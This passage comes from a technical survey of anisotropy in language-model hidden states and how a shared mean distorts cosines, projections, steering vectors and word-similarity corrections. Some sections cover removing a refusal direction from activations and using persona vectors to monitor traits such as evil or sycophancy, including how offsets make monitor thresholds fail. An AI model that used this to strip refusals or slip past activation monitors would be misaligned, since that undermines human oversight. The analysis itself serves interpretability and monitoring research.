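In a further experiment, the result depended heavily on the choice of measure. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk raised the learning rate of the 125M model's embeddings nearly sixfold under Coupled Adam. The mean-norm ratio rose only from 0.03 to 0.06, and the loss from 2.97 to 2.98, but an older isotropy measure fell from 0.83 to 0.01. That measure sums the exponentials of the embeddings' dot products with each of a set of directions and divides the smallest sum by the largest. The embeddings had mostly become longer rather than collapsed, and that measure fell sharply because its exponentials magnify the effect of length.

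Some shift remains in the largest models trained with Coupled Adam. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect, but did not test, that weight tying is the cause, because tied embeddings also get updates from their use as inputs, and those updates need not sum to zero.

They also did not measure hidden states. With weight tying, any vector shared by all embeddings enters the residual stream with every token. But the mean embedding weights every token in the vocabulary equally, while running text consists mostly of common tokens. If the embeddings of rare tokens have moved furthest, the average input state contains less of the shift than the mean embedding does. It is unknown how much of the anisotropy in middle layers would disappear with a different optimiser.

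### Self-attention

Godey and colleagues argue that rare tokens cannot be the whole explanation because byte-level models are also anisotropic. But even a byte-level model can have output embeddings for tokens that never occur, since valid text in UTF-8, the usual encoding, never contains 13 of the 256 possible byte values. The anisotropy of speech models that take audio as input is better evidence for their claim, though the training of these models differs from that of language models in many other ways.

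Godey and colleagues suggest that anisotropy arises because training favours sharp attention, in which most of a token's attention weight goes to a few tokens. An attention head computes a query and a key from each token's hidden state. The dot product of one token's query with another's key is a score, and softmax turns a token's scores into attention weights. Sharp attention requires large differences between scores, and they suggest that a shared drift of queries and keys makes such differences easier to produce.

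The first experiment added the same random vector to all the inputs of a single untrained BERT block. Longer vectors moved the attention scores further from zero and made the attention sharper, though the effect was small for short vectors. At every vector length, the outputs had a slightly higher average cosine similarity than the inputs, probably because an untrained head spreads its attention almost evenly and so adds nearly the same average to every token in a text.

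Across the published training checkpoints of MultiBERT, a set of repeated BERT training runs, the mean query and mean key in most heads came to point in similar or opposite directions. In one head they began to align within the first few steps, and in another they began to oppose each other only after 8% of training. The dot product of the two means grew in magnitude while attention became sharper.

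However, the growth of that dot product can't have sharpened the attention by itself. Write each query as the mean query plus a varying part, $q_i = \bar q + \tilde q_i$, and each key as $k_j = \bar k + \tilde k_j$. Then

$$q_i \cdot k_j = \bar q\cdot\bar k + \tilde q_i\cdot\bar k + \bar q\cdot\tilde k_j + \tilde q_i\cdot\tilde k_j$$

The first two terms are the same for every key j, and softmax ignores a constant added to all scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and so do scores of 12 and 11. A drift of the keys therefore has no effect on attention in BERT, but it can affect attention in models that rotate queries and keys according to position, such as Llama. A long mean query does affect attention, because the third term then raises every token's scores for the same keys. This can create an attention sink, so the drift may do more to create sinks than to sharpen attention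 in general.

A mean query can also come from a learned bias instead of the hidden states. In BERT, it equals $W\bar x + b$, where $\bar x$ is the mean of the states that enter the head, W is the query matrix, and b is the bias, so b could supply the whole mean query even if $\bar x$ were zero. Without a bias, the mean would have to come from the hidden states. Godey and colleagues acknowledge that they correlate factors without identifying causes, and that they have not proved sharp attention requires anisotropy.

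### What "inherent" can mean

Machina and Mercer (2024) reply directly in *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers*, reporting transformers with nearly isotropic spaces. The models are large Pythia models, and Machina and Mercer attribute the result to the absence of weight tying, according to Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk. The result seems to conflict with Schulte and Rügamer's, who found an average cosine of about 0.8 throughout Pythia-6.9B. But Schulte and Rügamer left out the last layer, and *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) lists Machina and Mercer's study among those of the last layer. Both results can hold if the last layer or the final normalisation removes most of the common mean.

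The claim that anisotropy is "inherent" to transformers is compatible with the counterexamples only if "inherent" describes a tendency, meaning that training a transformer usually produces a shared drift somewhere, but other parts of the model can prevent or cancel it. This is weaker than the title of Godey and colleagues' paper suggests, but it is about as much as their evidence supports. A single isotropic layer would refute the stronger claim that every layer of every transformer is anisotropic. Pythia fits the claim that every transformer has at least one anisotropic layer, but the image model MiT does not, because it is close to isotropic in all its layers.

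Comparing Pythia with other model families does not isolate the effect of weight tying, because they differ in other ways too. The self-attention explanation has the same problem.

| Proposed cause | Main evidence | Tested by intervention? | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare tokens pushed in one direction | Derivation, embeddings of trained models | No | Six-layer translation model |
| Token frequency behind outlier dimensions | Correlation | No | BERT, RoBERTa |
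| Adam's scaling | Derivation, change of optimiser | Yes, for embeddings | Up to 2.6 billion parameters |
| Sharp attention | Correlation during training | Only in an untrained block | BERT |
| Weight tying | Comparison between model families | No | Pythia and others |

None of these tests changes a proposed cause in a full training run and then measures the cosines between hidden states. Comparing models is also difficult because batch size alone can change their geometry. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* finds that larger batches consistently give a higher effective rank, a measure of how many directions a set of vectors uses, without reliably improving the model. It also finds that effective rank drops substantially when weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, is weaker. Checkpoint studies such as *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*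 (on EuroBERT, Pythia and SmolLM2) can show when anisotropy arises, but they can't separate the proposed causes unless the training runs differ in one of them at a time.

### Training with a penalty

Another kind of experiment changes anisotropy itself. This tests whether anisotropy does harm, and not where it comes from.

Gao and colleagues added the average cosine between word embeddings to the training loss. This penalty shrinks a shared mean, but an average cosine does not detect variance that is uneven across directions. In *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues prove that the embeddings can still degenerate under certain conditions despite the penalty. *Improving Neural Language Generation with Spectrum Control* instead controls the singular values of the output embeddings, which measure how far the embeddings extend along each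 of their main directions.

With Gao and colleagues' penalty, BLEU scores for English–German translation, which measure overlap with human translations, rose from 27.3 to 28.4 for a small transformer and from 28.4 to 28.9 for a larger one. The perplexity of a recurrent language model fell from 65.8 to 64.1. The recurrent model was trained with a form of SGD that should cause little drift in the mean embedding, so its improvement may have come from something other than removing drift.

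*Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (Rudman and Eickhoff, 2023) introduces I-STAR, which acts directly on the hidden states by adding a penalty based on IsoScore to the loss. The penalty can make their variance more or less even across directions. A single training batch is too small to estimate this evenness well, because 700 states in 768 dimensions have no variance in at least 69 directions, no matter how even the true distribution is. I-STAR therefore combines each batch's covariance matrix with one from 250,000 states collected before training. Without this step, performance dropped by up to about 6%.

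With I-STAR, less isotropy sometimes improved results. This does not contradict Gao and colleagues, because their cosine penalty acts on the mean of the word embeddings, while I-STAR acts on the spread of variance in the hidden states. I-STAR pools the layers, so this variance includes differences between the layers' means. A model could therefore benefit from uneven variance in its hidden states and still do better without a shared shift in its embeddings.

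## What studies of concept directions show about raw projections

The common mean, whatever its cause, is present both in the hidden states researchers use to compute a concept direction and in the new states they project onto it. Taking a difference in means cancels the common mean by subtracting one average from another, but it remains in the projection of a new state. Researchers can therefore compute a sound direction and still misread the states they project onto it.

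### Where refusal is zero

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses a common design. At each layer of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, it computes a refusal direction r as the average state on prompts that the model refused minus the average on prompts that it answered. It then takes the cosine between r and the state of a new question at one fixed token near the end of the prompt. The common mean cancels in r, but nothing is subtracted from the question's state, so the cosine is

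$$\cos(h,r)=\frac{\mu\cdot\hat r+x\cdot\hat r}{\|h\|}$$

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. This cosine can rank questions in one format, but because of the offset, its value for a single question does not show whether the model represents that question as something to refuse. It may also differ between multiple-choice and open-ended questions even if refusal does not.

The position of zero also matters when researchers remove a direction. To check that r controls refusal, the same study subtracts a state's whole projection:

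$$\tilde h = h-(h\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r$$

Removing the direction gives every state a projection of zero. In the earlier invented example, the offset is 3 and the concept contributes +1 or −1, so refused prompts have a projection of 4 and harmless prompts have 2. Removal moves both to 0, which is outside the range of the original projections. The harmless prompts shift by 2, although the model was not refusing them.

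Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose instead treat refusal as an affine function of the hidden state, in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024). An affine function is a linear function plus a constant. Here the constant comes from a reference point c:

$$f(h)=(h-c)\cdot\hat r = h\cdot\hat r-c\cdot\hat r$$

Measuring refusal requires a direction r̂, along which it increases, and a reference point c, where it is zero. To remove refusal from a state h, we subtract only f(h) r̂, which gives every state the same projection onto r̂ as c. If c is the average state on prompts that the model answered, the projections for refused prompts move from 4 to 2 and those for answered prompts stay at 2.

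Several reference points are defensible, and they give different values for the same prompts:

| Reference point | Refused prompt | Answered prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 |
| Average over broad text, a tenth of it refused | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| Average of answered prompts | 2 | 0 |
| Midpoint between the two averages | 1 | −1 |

The choice of reference point changes only the sign and size of the values, but judging a single prompt requires both. The midpoint is a natural threshold for classifying prompts, while the average of answered prompts is a better target for removal.

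Later steering methods include the constant. Steering means changing the hidden states while the model writes, for example by adding a vector. Linear-AcT, from 2025, fits an affine map for each coordinate from its values without the concept to its values with the concept. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with adding a difference in means. On AxBench, a benchmark of open-ended concepts with a maximum score of 2, Linear-AcT scored 0.58 in Qwen3-8B, against 0.41 for the difference in means. On emotions it did worse, scoring 50.9 out of 100 against 61.9. Linear-AcT also changes several layers at once, so these results do not isolate the effect of the constant.

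### Steering with the mean subtracted

A difference in means needs examples without the concept, and some behaviours have no obvious opposite. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, 2023) instead averages the hidden states over examples of the desired behaviour and subtracts an average over broader text. In the version that *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (2024) describes, the examples are prompts that demonstrate a task, and the broader text is a sample of GPT-2's training data.

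Without the subtraction, the added vector is almost entirely the common mean. Suppose the common mean has length 30 and the behaviour adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. The average over the examples then has a cosine of 0.999 with the common mean, and adding it to a state adds one unit of the behaviour and thirty units of the common mean. If the state's own varying part has length 10, that part falls from 32% of the state's length to 16%. After the next layer normalises its input, the varying part is about half the size it would have been, and the state contains very little of the intended behaviour.

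Mean-centring improved steering of GPT-J, a 2021 language model, at its best layer but not at every layer. Jorgensen and colleagues did not settle what role anisotropy played. The gain seemed largest in the most anisotropic models, but changes in anisotropy between layers did not predict where centring would help.

Subtracting an average over broad text removes only what the examples share with broad text. If all the examples are short dialogues, the vector will also contain whatever distinguishes short dialogues from other text. Xenos and colleagues reduce this problem by computing the average state for each of many concepts and subtracting the mean of these averages from each one. On AxBench, this did better in three models than subtracting the average of a single set of examples without the concept. By their reported gains, the advantage was roughly 0.2 to 0.3 points out of 2.

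This improvement must come from the choice of comparison texts, not from removing the common mean, because a constant offset cancels in both versions. In a further test of the full method, which also filters the vector, scores rose markedly once 5 to 10 other concepts were included, peaked at 20 and fell at 50.

### Same pole and same direction

Zeng and colleagues' work on models that generate both text and images shows the difference between comparing states and comparing directions most clearly. They asked whether the states for happy sentences and happy images lie close together, and whether the direction from sad to happy is the same in text and in images. They call the two ends of a concept, such as happy and sad, its poles.

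Comparing the average happy sentence with the average happy image requires a decision about the common mean. At the middle layers of the three models, scaling the states and subtracting the midpoint between the text and image means changed the average cosine between random single tokens as follows:

| Model | Two text tokens | Two image tokens | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAR | 0.75 → 0.17 | 0.74 → 0.16 | 0.65 → −0.17 |
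| Emu3.5 | 0.36 → 0.15 | 0.45 → 0.18 | 0.17 → −0.16 |
| Liquid | 0.51 → 0.09 | 0.50 → 0.07 | 0.42 → −0.08 |

The cosines do not fall to zero because the midpoint is neither the text mean nor the image mean. Let m_T and m_I be the two means after scaling. Subtracting their midpoint leaves text with a mean of g = (m_T − m_I)/2 and images with a mean of −g. For states of length 1, the raw average cosines are the dot products of these means, so in UniAR

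$$\|g\|^2=\frac{0.75+0.74-2(0.65)}{4}\approx 0.048$$

By the same kind of calculation, the average squared length of a centred state is about 0.30. The expected cosine is therefore about 0.048/0.30 = 0.16 within a modality and −0.16 between modalities, close to the measured values. The predictions for Emu3.5 and Liquid are also correct to within about 0.01. The average cosines that remain after centring therefore come almost entirely from the gap between text and images.

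A comparison of averages also depends heavily on the centre. In UniAR, the cosine between the average text state and the average image state is 0.65/√(0.75 × 0.74) = 0.87 before centring and exactly −1 after. Neither value measures whether the model represents happiness the same way in text and images. The centred cosines between matching poles have the same weakness. They are negative for all eight concepts in all three models, ranging from −0.31 to −0.76.

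Centring does not change the distances between vectors. The average happy image in UniAR was 53 times as far from the average happy sentence as from the average sad image. For the other concepts, this ratio ranged from 7 (near and far objects) to 40 (left and right). The ratios depend heavily on the size of the edit between the two images. An image-editing model made each happy and sad pair from one picture, with instructions to change only the facial expression, so their averages were bound to be close. The ratios show that the gap between text and images is large compared with such an edit, but they show little about happiness in particular.

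The step from sad to happy does not depend on the centre at all, because any constant vector cancels within each modality. Zeng and colleagues could also check the cosines between such steps against behaviour. They steered images with vectors computed from text, and text with vectors computed from images, and asked another language model which outputs showed more of the concept. Recovery is the transferred vector's effect divided by that of a vector computed in the same modality. The table gives results for UniAR's middle layers:

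| Concept | Cosine between text and image directions | Recovery when text vectors steer images | Recovery when image vectors steer text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Emotion | 0.47 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Age | 0.31 | 1.29 | 0.74 |
| Cleanness | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Chaos | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Depth | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Size | −0.02 | 0.73 | 0.18 |

When text vectors steered images, transfer tended to be better when the cosine was higher (a rank correlation of 0.76 over three layer ranges). When image vectors steered text, the correlation was only 0.17 and not significant. Over all three models, it was 0.38. Depth transferred well both ways even though its cosine was only 0.03, so two nearly orthogonal directions can still have similar effects on the model's output.

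Recovery probably overstates how well the transferred vectors work, because each kind of vector was tested over its own range of strengths, and the range was often wider for transferred vectors. But if the effect depended only on the shared component, a slightly greater strength could not make up for a cosine of 0.03. The later layers presumably turn both directions into similar outputs. The common mean does not affect a cosine between differences in means, but that cosine is still only a partial guide to whether two directions have the same effect.

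### Persona vectors as monitors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as concept directions for character traits such as evil or sycophancy. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) describes how to compute one from five pairs of system prompts, which are instructions placed before a conversation. One prompt in each pair encourages the trait and the other discourages it. The model answers 20 questions under each prompt, which gives 200 responses. The hidden states are averaged over each response, and the persona vector is the difference between the mean for the encouraging prompts and the mean for the discouraging ones.

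*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) lists monitoring fine-tuning and filtering training data among the uses of persona vectors. Projection can be used for both, and for scoring a single response. These uses differ in what they subtract, so they would fail under different conditions.

A response's score is the projection of its average state onto the persona vector v. The score includes the offset μ·v, so a fixed alarm threshold will fail if the mean μ shifts, for instance because users start writing in another language or the developer changes the prompt format. The model would then seem more or less evil, even though the character of its answers had not changed.

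To measure the effect of fine-tuning, one can run the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts and project the change in the average state:

$$\Delta s=(\bar h_{\text{after}}-\bar h_{\text{before}})\cdot\hat v$$

The original offset cancels here, but any movement of the common mean during fine-tuning remains. For example, if fine-tuning on code moves all states by a vector of length 5 that has a cosine of 0.2 with the persona vector, every score rises by 1, which is as much as the concept itself contributes in the running example. One can measure this change on neutral prompts and subtract it, but if training has made the model malicious even on those prompts, the subtraction also removes some of the effect one wants to detect.

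To filter data, one can project a training response onto the concept direction and subtract the projection of the model's own response to the same prompt. This cancels the offset, much of the prompt's contribution, and any shift in the common mean that affects both responses equally. It does not cancel differences in length, formatting or writing style between the two responses, so a dataset of terse human answers could still score high or low because they are terse.

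Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared persona vectors themselves across the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, a model whose developers published intermediate checkpoints. For steering, they scaled each vector to the average length of the hidden states at the steered layer, because this length changes considerably during training. A strength of 0.5 therefore always adds a vector half that average length. They made no subtraction other than the difference in means used to compute the vectors.

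Their earliest usable vectors had a cosine of about 0.3 with the vector for the same trait at the end of pretraining, and the cosine rose steadily from there. That is far above what isotropic random directions would give, but it could partly come from high-variance directions that are present throughout training, since Kovaleva and colleagues found that outlier dimensions emerge early. The steering results are better evidence that the persona itself persists, because vectors from the first 0.22% of pretraining could still steer the finished chat model.

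### Does the persona turn, or the whole stream?

Izawa and colleagues looked for the layer at which a persona forms by computing a persona vector at each layer and comparing the vectors by cosine similarity. In the residual stream, the vector's direction changed gradually at first, turned sharply at the attention step of one layer, and then stayed nearly constant. The sharp turn was at layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B.

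Because layers add their outputs to the stream, differences in means add up as well. If v is the persona vector before a layer and Δ is the difference in means of the layer's output, then

$$v_\ell=v_{\ell-1}+\Delta_\ell$$

Any constant that the layer adds to all states cancels in Δ. A sharp turn therefore requires the layer's output to differ strongly between the two sets of responses. If v has length 1 and Δ is perpendicular to it with length 2, the cosine between the old and new vectors is 1/√5 ≈ 0.45. The new vector is also more than twice as long, so later outputs of the same size turn it less. This greater length may explain some of the stability after the turn.

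The turn in the persona vectors could also reflect a general change in how the model processes text at that layer. To test this, Izawa and colleagues averaged the hidden states of responses to 1,000 questions from OpenAssistant, a collection of assistant conversations, and computed the same layer-to-layer cosines for these averages. In Llama, the averages did not change sharply at the layer where the persona vectors turned. In Qwen, they followed a pattern somewhat like that of the persona vectors but changed less sharply.

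An average over 1,000 responses is close to the common mean for this kind of text, so the control tests whether persona vectors change direction across layers because the common mean does. It gives good evidence against that explanation in Llama and weaker evidence in Qwen, where the comparison relies on judging two heat maps by eye. But the common mean can be a poor indicator of other general changes. If a few outlier dimensions dominate it, its direction may hardly change from layer to layer even when the high-variance directions do.

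A closer control would be a difference in means for an unrelated contrast, such as answers about cooking minus answers about geography, which would cancel the common mean as the persona vector does. If this difference turned at the same layer as the persona vector, the turn would have little to do with personas. All six traits that Izawa and colleagues studied turned at or next to the same layer in each model. That layer may form personas in general, or it may be where the model starts to act on any system prompt.

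The interventions by Izawa and colleagues are stronger evidence than the cosines. When they added persona vectors to the outputs of single attention and MLP steps, traits increased substantially only at the attention steps identified by the turn. Within those steps, three attention heads contributed most, and setting their outputs to zero sharply reduced the traits. The researchers had ranked the heads by dot product, which could favour heads with long outputs, but they found the same heads when they repeated the ranking with cosines.

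### How an unrelated topic enters a direction

A difference in means cancels the common mean, but an imbalance between its two sets of texts can still affect it. Xenos and colleagues measured this effect by creating an imbalance deliberately. They grouped instructions into five topics by clustering the model's hidden states, then built two training sets of equal size for each of ten AxBench concepts. One set kept the natural mix of topics, while about 90% of the other came from a single topic.

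They computed a steering vector from each set by subtracting the mean over all concepts. The vector from the skewed set had a cosine of 0.849 with the planted topic direction, and the steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic direction from the vector raised the score to 0.583. So the vector still contained the information about the concept, but the topic had largely obscured it.

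Since 0.849² = 0.72, the topic accounted for 72% of the vector's squared length. The test measured steering, but this overlap would also distort projections. With the vector scaled to length 1, the part at right angles to the topic has length √(1 − 0.72) ≈ 0.53. A text whose state extends 2 units along the topic direction alone has a projection of 1.70, while one that extends 2 units along the remaining part alone has a projection of 1.06. Ranking texts by projection would therefore place the first text above the second, even though the first is irrelevant to the concept.

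Xenos and colleagues' own method needs no topic labels and keeps only the part of the vector along which the target concept varies more than the other concepts do. With the skewed data, its vector had a cosine of only 0.071 with the topic direction and scored 0.543, 12% lower than with balanced data. The planted topic favours such a method, because clustering the hidden states almost guarantees a direction with high variance. A skew of 90% is also extreme. A subtler confound, such as a slight difference in politeness between the two sets, might be harder to filter out.

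Sofroniew and colleagues removed the top principal components of neutral text from their emotion directions. This should remove a topic that varies a lot in the neutral text, but not one that is rare there. It also removes any part of an emotion that lies along those components. Their qualitative findings held without this step, so topic content in the directions probably did not drive them, but it might with a smaller or less balanced set of texts.

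### From labelled examples to a new input

Most of the cosines in these studies compare one direction with another, and all of them divide by the lengths of both vectors. The table shows what each study subtracts before taking the cosine and which claim depends on it.

| Study | Cosine between | Subtracted | Claim that depends on it | Sensitive to the common mean? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* | A question's state and the refusal direction | Nothing from the state | How strongly a question evokes refusal | Yes |
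| Zeng and colleagues | Average happy sentence and average happy image | Midpoint of the text and image means | Text and images occupy separate regions | Yes, the choice of centre matters |
| Zeng and colleagues | Happy minus sad in text and in images | The opposite pole | Text and images share a direction | No |
| Izawa and colleagues | Persona vectors at different layers | Responses without the trait | Where a persona forms | No |
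| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | Persona vectors at different checkpoints | Responses without the trait | When a persona becomes stable | No |
| Xenos and colleagues | Steering vector and topic direction | Mean over all concepts | How much of the topic leaks in | No |

Measurements that a constant offset does not affect provide no information about an individual input. Determining whether a particular prompt contains a concept requires projecting its hidden state onto the concept direction, and that projection includes the offset.

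Good results on labelled examples do not remove this problem. Suppose the offset is 3 for the labelled prompts, with refused prompts projecting to 3 + 1 = 4 and answered ones to 3 − 1 = 2. A threshold of 3 classifies them all correctly, and the AUROC is 1. In another language, where the offset is 5, a harmless prompt projects to 5 − 1 = 4, so the threshold wrongly marks it as one to refuse. The AUROC doesn't reflect this error because none of the labelled prompts were in that language.

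A high AUROC also does not show which difference between the two labelled sets the projection measures. In the planted-topic test, a vector that mostly encodes topic would separate on-topic examples from others very well. It would also score well on a test set with the same topic skew, but it would fail on texts about anything else.

A vector may push a model towards a concept even when its projection mainly measures something else, so successful steering is not enough to validate the projection either. The skewed vector in that test still scored 0.306, while the three unsteered models scored only 0.15 to 0.17 on the full set of 50 concepts. This comparison is rough because the two sets of concepts differ.

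A projection is better evidence about a new input when the labelled examples match that input in source, language and format, and their activations come from the same layer and token position. The offset then affects the examples and the input alike, so the examples can show what projection to expect with and without the concept.

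## Centring, standardisation and whitening tested against outside standards

When there are no matched examples to compare a new input with, the alternative is to transform the hidden states so that anisotropy distorts cosines and projections less. A lower average cosine doesn't show that the remaining similarities mean more. Bihani and Rayz centred the states of four models and removed one principal component, and the average cosine of random pairs fell to about zero at every layer. Centring alone nearly guarantees this, because centred states add up to zero, so their dot products average almost zero whatever the states contain. Occurrences of the same word sense also became more alike, but one step of the method uses sense labels to move those occurrences together, so this gain doesn't test the correction either.

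A better test compares the corrected cosines with something outside the geometry, such as people's ratings of how similar two words are.

### What each transformation removes

Centring replaces a state h with x = h − μ. This removes the common mean but leaves the variance just as uneven. Standardisation also divides each coordinate of x by its standard deviation, which equalises the variances of the coordinates but does not remove a dominant direction that mixes many of them.

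Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, centre the vectors and then remove the top k principal components u₁, …, u_k:

$$h' = x-\sum_{i=1}^{k}(u_i\cdot x)\,u_i$$

They recommend a k of about d/100, which is 7 for 768 dimensions and 41 for 4,096. Their printed algorithm uses u_i·h instead of u_i·x. Taken literally, that leaves the constant −(u_i·μ)u_i in every vector for each removed direction, so if μ lies along those directions, −μ is added to every vector.

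Ranking replaces each coordinate with its rank within the vector, from 1 for the smallest to d for the largest. The correlation between two vectors' ranks is Spearman's ρ. A coordinate that is always the largest of 768 adds only about 3/d = 0.004 to this correlation, however extreme its value. Ranking also needs no reference sample. But if the common mean is spread over many coordinates, unrelated states still have similar rankings.

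Whitening rotates x onto its principal components and divides by the standard deviation along each one. In the notation of *WhiteningBERT* (2021), adapted to column vectors, U holds the components and D the variances along them:

$$z = D^{-1/2}\,U^{\top}x$$

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, go beyond linear maps with a method called BERT-flow. They train an invertible network f so that z = f⁻¹(h) follows a standard Gaussian distribution, which is isotropic. Training maximises the average of

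$$\log p(z)+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f^{-1}(h)}{\partial h}\right|$$

The first term rewards values of z near the origin, and the second penalises squeezing all the states together. Each step of the network leaves some coordinates unchanged and adds a learned function of them to the rest. Subtracting the same function undoes the step, so the network is invertible.

| Transformation | Removes | Leaves in place |
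|---|---|---|
| Centring | Common mean | Uneven variance |
| Standardisation | Common mean, uneven variance between coordinates | Dominant directions that mix coordinates |
| Removing k components | Common mean, variance along the top k directions | Uneven variance among the rest |
| Ranking | Extreme size of single coordinates | A common mean spread over many coordinates |
| Whitening | Common mean, all differences in variance | Structure that the covariance matrix misses |
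| BERT-flow | In principle, any departure from a Gaussian | Whatever the trained network fails to fit |

### Human judgements of word similarity

Mu and Viswanath worked with fixed word vectors from Word2Vec and GloVe. A word's position along the top two components depended heavily on its frequency. Removing the mean and two or three components brought the cosines closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons. The largest gain was for GloVe on rare words, where the rank correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.52. The exception was GloVe on RG65, where the correlation fell from 0.77 to 0.74, but that dataset has only 65 word pairs. Accuracy on analogies, which depend on differences between vectors, rose by just 0.4%. Mu and Viswanath suggest that the subtraction already cancels part of the dominant components.

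Timkey and van Schijndel ran the fullest comparison for transformers, using the same four models as their ablations. For each of 1,894 words, they averaged the vectors from 200 to 500 occurrences to get one vector per layer. They computed similarities for 4,577 word pairs from RG65, WS353, SimLex-999 and SimVerb-3500, then measured the rank correlation with human ratings and averaged it over the four datasets.

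| Correction | Effect on agreement with people | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Standardisation | Most successful, with gains in nearly all layers | Early layers of BERT |
| Removing seven components | Generally effective | Last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 |
| Centring only | Substantial gains in most models | Last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet |
| Ranking | Significant gains in every layer of every model | Often smaller gains than the first two |

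Centring failed in those last layers because a few coordinates kept their enormous variance and so still determined which pairs looked similar. In GPT-2's last layer, cosines computed without the top three coordinates explain only 23% of the variance in the original cosines.

The effect of removing components depended heavily on k, the number removed. In RoBERTa's last layer, removing one component worked better than removing seven, while in GPT-2's last layer no value of k helped significantly.

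After correction, late layers matched human ratings as well as middle layers did, and sometimes better. This undercuts one explanation for the earlier finding that cosines in these models' final layers hardly correlated with human ratings, which was that late layers give up general word meaning to specialise in prediction. Standardisation is invertible, since multiplying by the standard deviations and adding the mean recovers the original state. The raw states therefore already contained the information about word meaning, but the raw cosine failed to reflect it.

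This result does not show that late layers keep all information, because the test used only 12-layer models and averaged hundreds of occurrences of each word, which discards whatever depends on context.

Sajjad, Alam and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations*, tested the same four models on seven word-similarity datasets and three analogy datasets. They also found the largest gains in higher layers, but their results clearly differed for RoBERTa's last two layers, where standardisation suddenly made performance worse. These layers have very low variance, so Sajjad and colleagues suspect that standardisation amplified noise. Combining standardisation with component removal gave the best or nearly the best result in every layer.

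They also tried rescaling each coordinate to run from 0 to 1, which did worse than no correction. One likely reason is that this creates a new common mean. If every coordinate averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the expected cosine of unrelated states is 0.25/0.26 = 0.96.

### Sentence similarity and classifiers

For whole sentences, Li and colleagues averaged the token states of BERT's last layer and compared the cosines with human ratings on STS-B:

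| Correction | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| None | 0.473 |
| Removing 1 component | 0.518 |
| Standardisation | 0.555 |
| Removing 10 components | 0.604 |
| Standardisation, removing 6 components | 0.635 |
| BERT-flow | 0.656 |

Here standardisation does worse than removing ten components, whereas in Timkey and van Schijndel's test it did best. The difference may come from the choice of k. Li and colleagues chose k from 1 to 20 using rated validation pairs, while Timkey and van Schijndel fixed it at seven in their main comparison. With k = 1, removing components does worse than standardisation on STS-B too.

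The uncorrected baseline is also weak. Averaging the last two layers instead of using only the last raised the correlation from 0.473 to 0.590, and adding the BERT-flow correction raised it to 0.707. So the choice of layers mattered about as much as the correction.

BERT-flow seems to help partly by reducing the effect of shared wording. "I like this restaurant" and "I dislike this restaurant" differ by one word but mean opposite things. Similarity correlated with edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one sentence into the other) at −0.50 for BERT's cosines, −0.28 after BERT-flow and −0.25 for human ratings. *TSDAE* (2021) reports reproducing the original BERT-flow results. However, the literature review *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) cites a finding that BERT-flow does worse than plain BERT averages when sentences are compared by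 Euclidean distance.

Whitening takes much less computation than BERT-flow because it needs only a mean and a covariance matrix. *Isotropic Representation Can Improve Dense Retrieval* (2022) applies both methods to search, ranking documents by their similarity to a query, and fits them to either single tokens or whole texts. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) uses whitening to choose training examples for language models. According to that paper, whitening improves retrieval in many cases, even with fewer dimensions.

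Correction can also help when the states are input to a classifier, although the classifier could in principle learn to rescale them. Sajjad and colleagues trained a recurrent network on the frozen states for six language tasks. On QNLI, which asks whether a passage answers a question, standardisation raised accuracy in XLNet's last layer from 66.6% to 82.2%. On sentiment classification, accuracy changed by at most 1%.

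The same study shows that standardisation can change which layer seems to hold a property. It used a linear classifier to pick out the coordinates most useful for identifying parts of speech. BERT's last layer contributed the fewest of these coordinates before standardisation but was among the top contributors afterwards. In XLNet, the input embeddings went from contributing none to contributing the most. The classifier's penalty on large weights explains at least part of this. A coordinate with a standard deviation of 10 needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect as one with a standard deviation of 1, so the penalty favours layers with large values.

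### The choice of inner product

Standardisation and whitening can also be seen as centring followed by a cosine with a different inner product. The ordinary dot product x·x′ becomes

$$\langle x,x'\rangle_M=x^\top M x'$$

where M is the identity matrix for plain centring, a diagonal matrix of 1/σ_i² for standardisation, and the inverse covariance matrix Σ⁻¹ for whitening. The question is then what justifies one M over another.

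Training does not always determine the cosine similarity between two embeddings. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) make this point in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* for linear models like those behind recommendation systems. Such a model predicts how much a user likes an item from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. Suppose two items have vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0. If the first coordinate of every item is multiplied by 3 and the first coordinate of every user is divided by 3, all predictions stay the same, but the items become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. Some forms of regularisation rule out this rescaling, but under those that allow it, the cosines are arbitrary.

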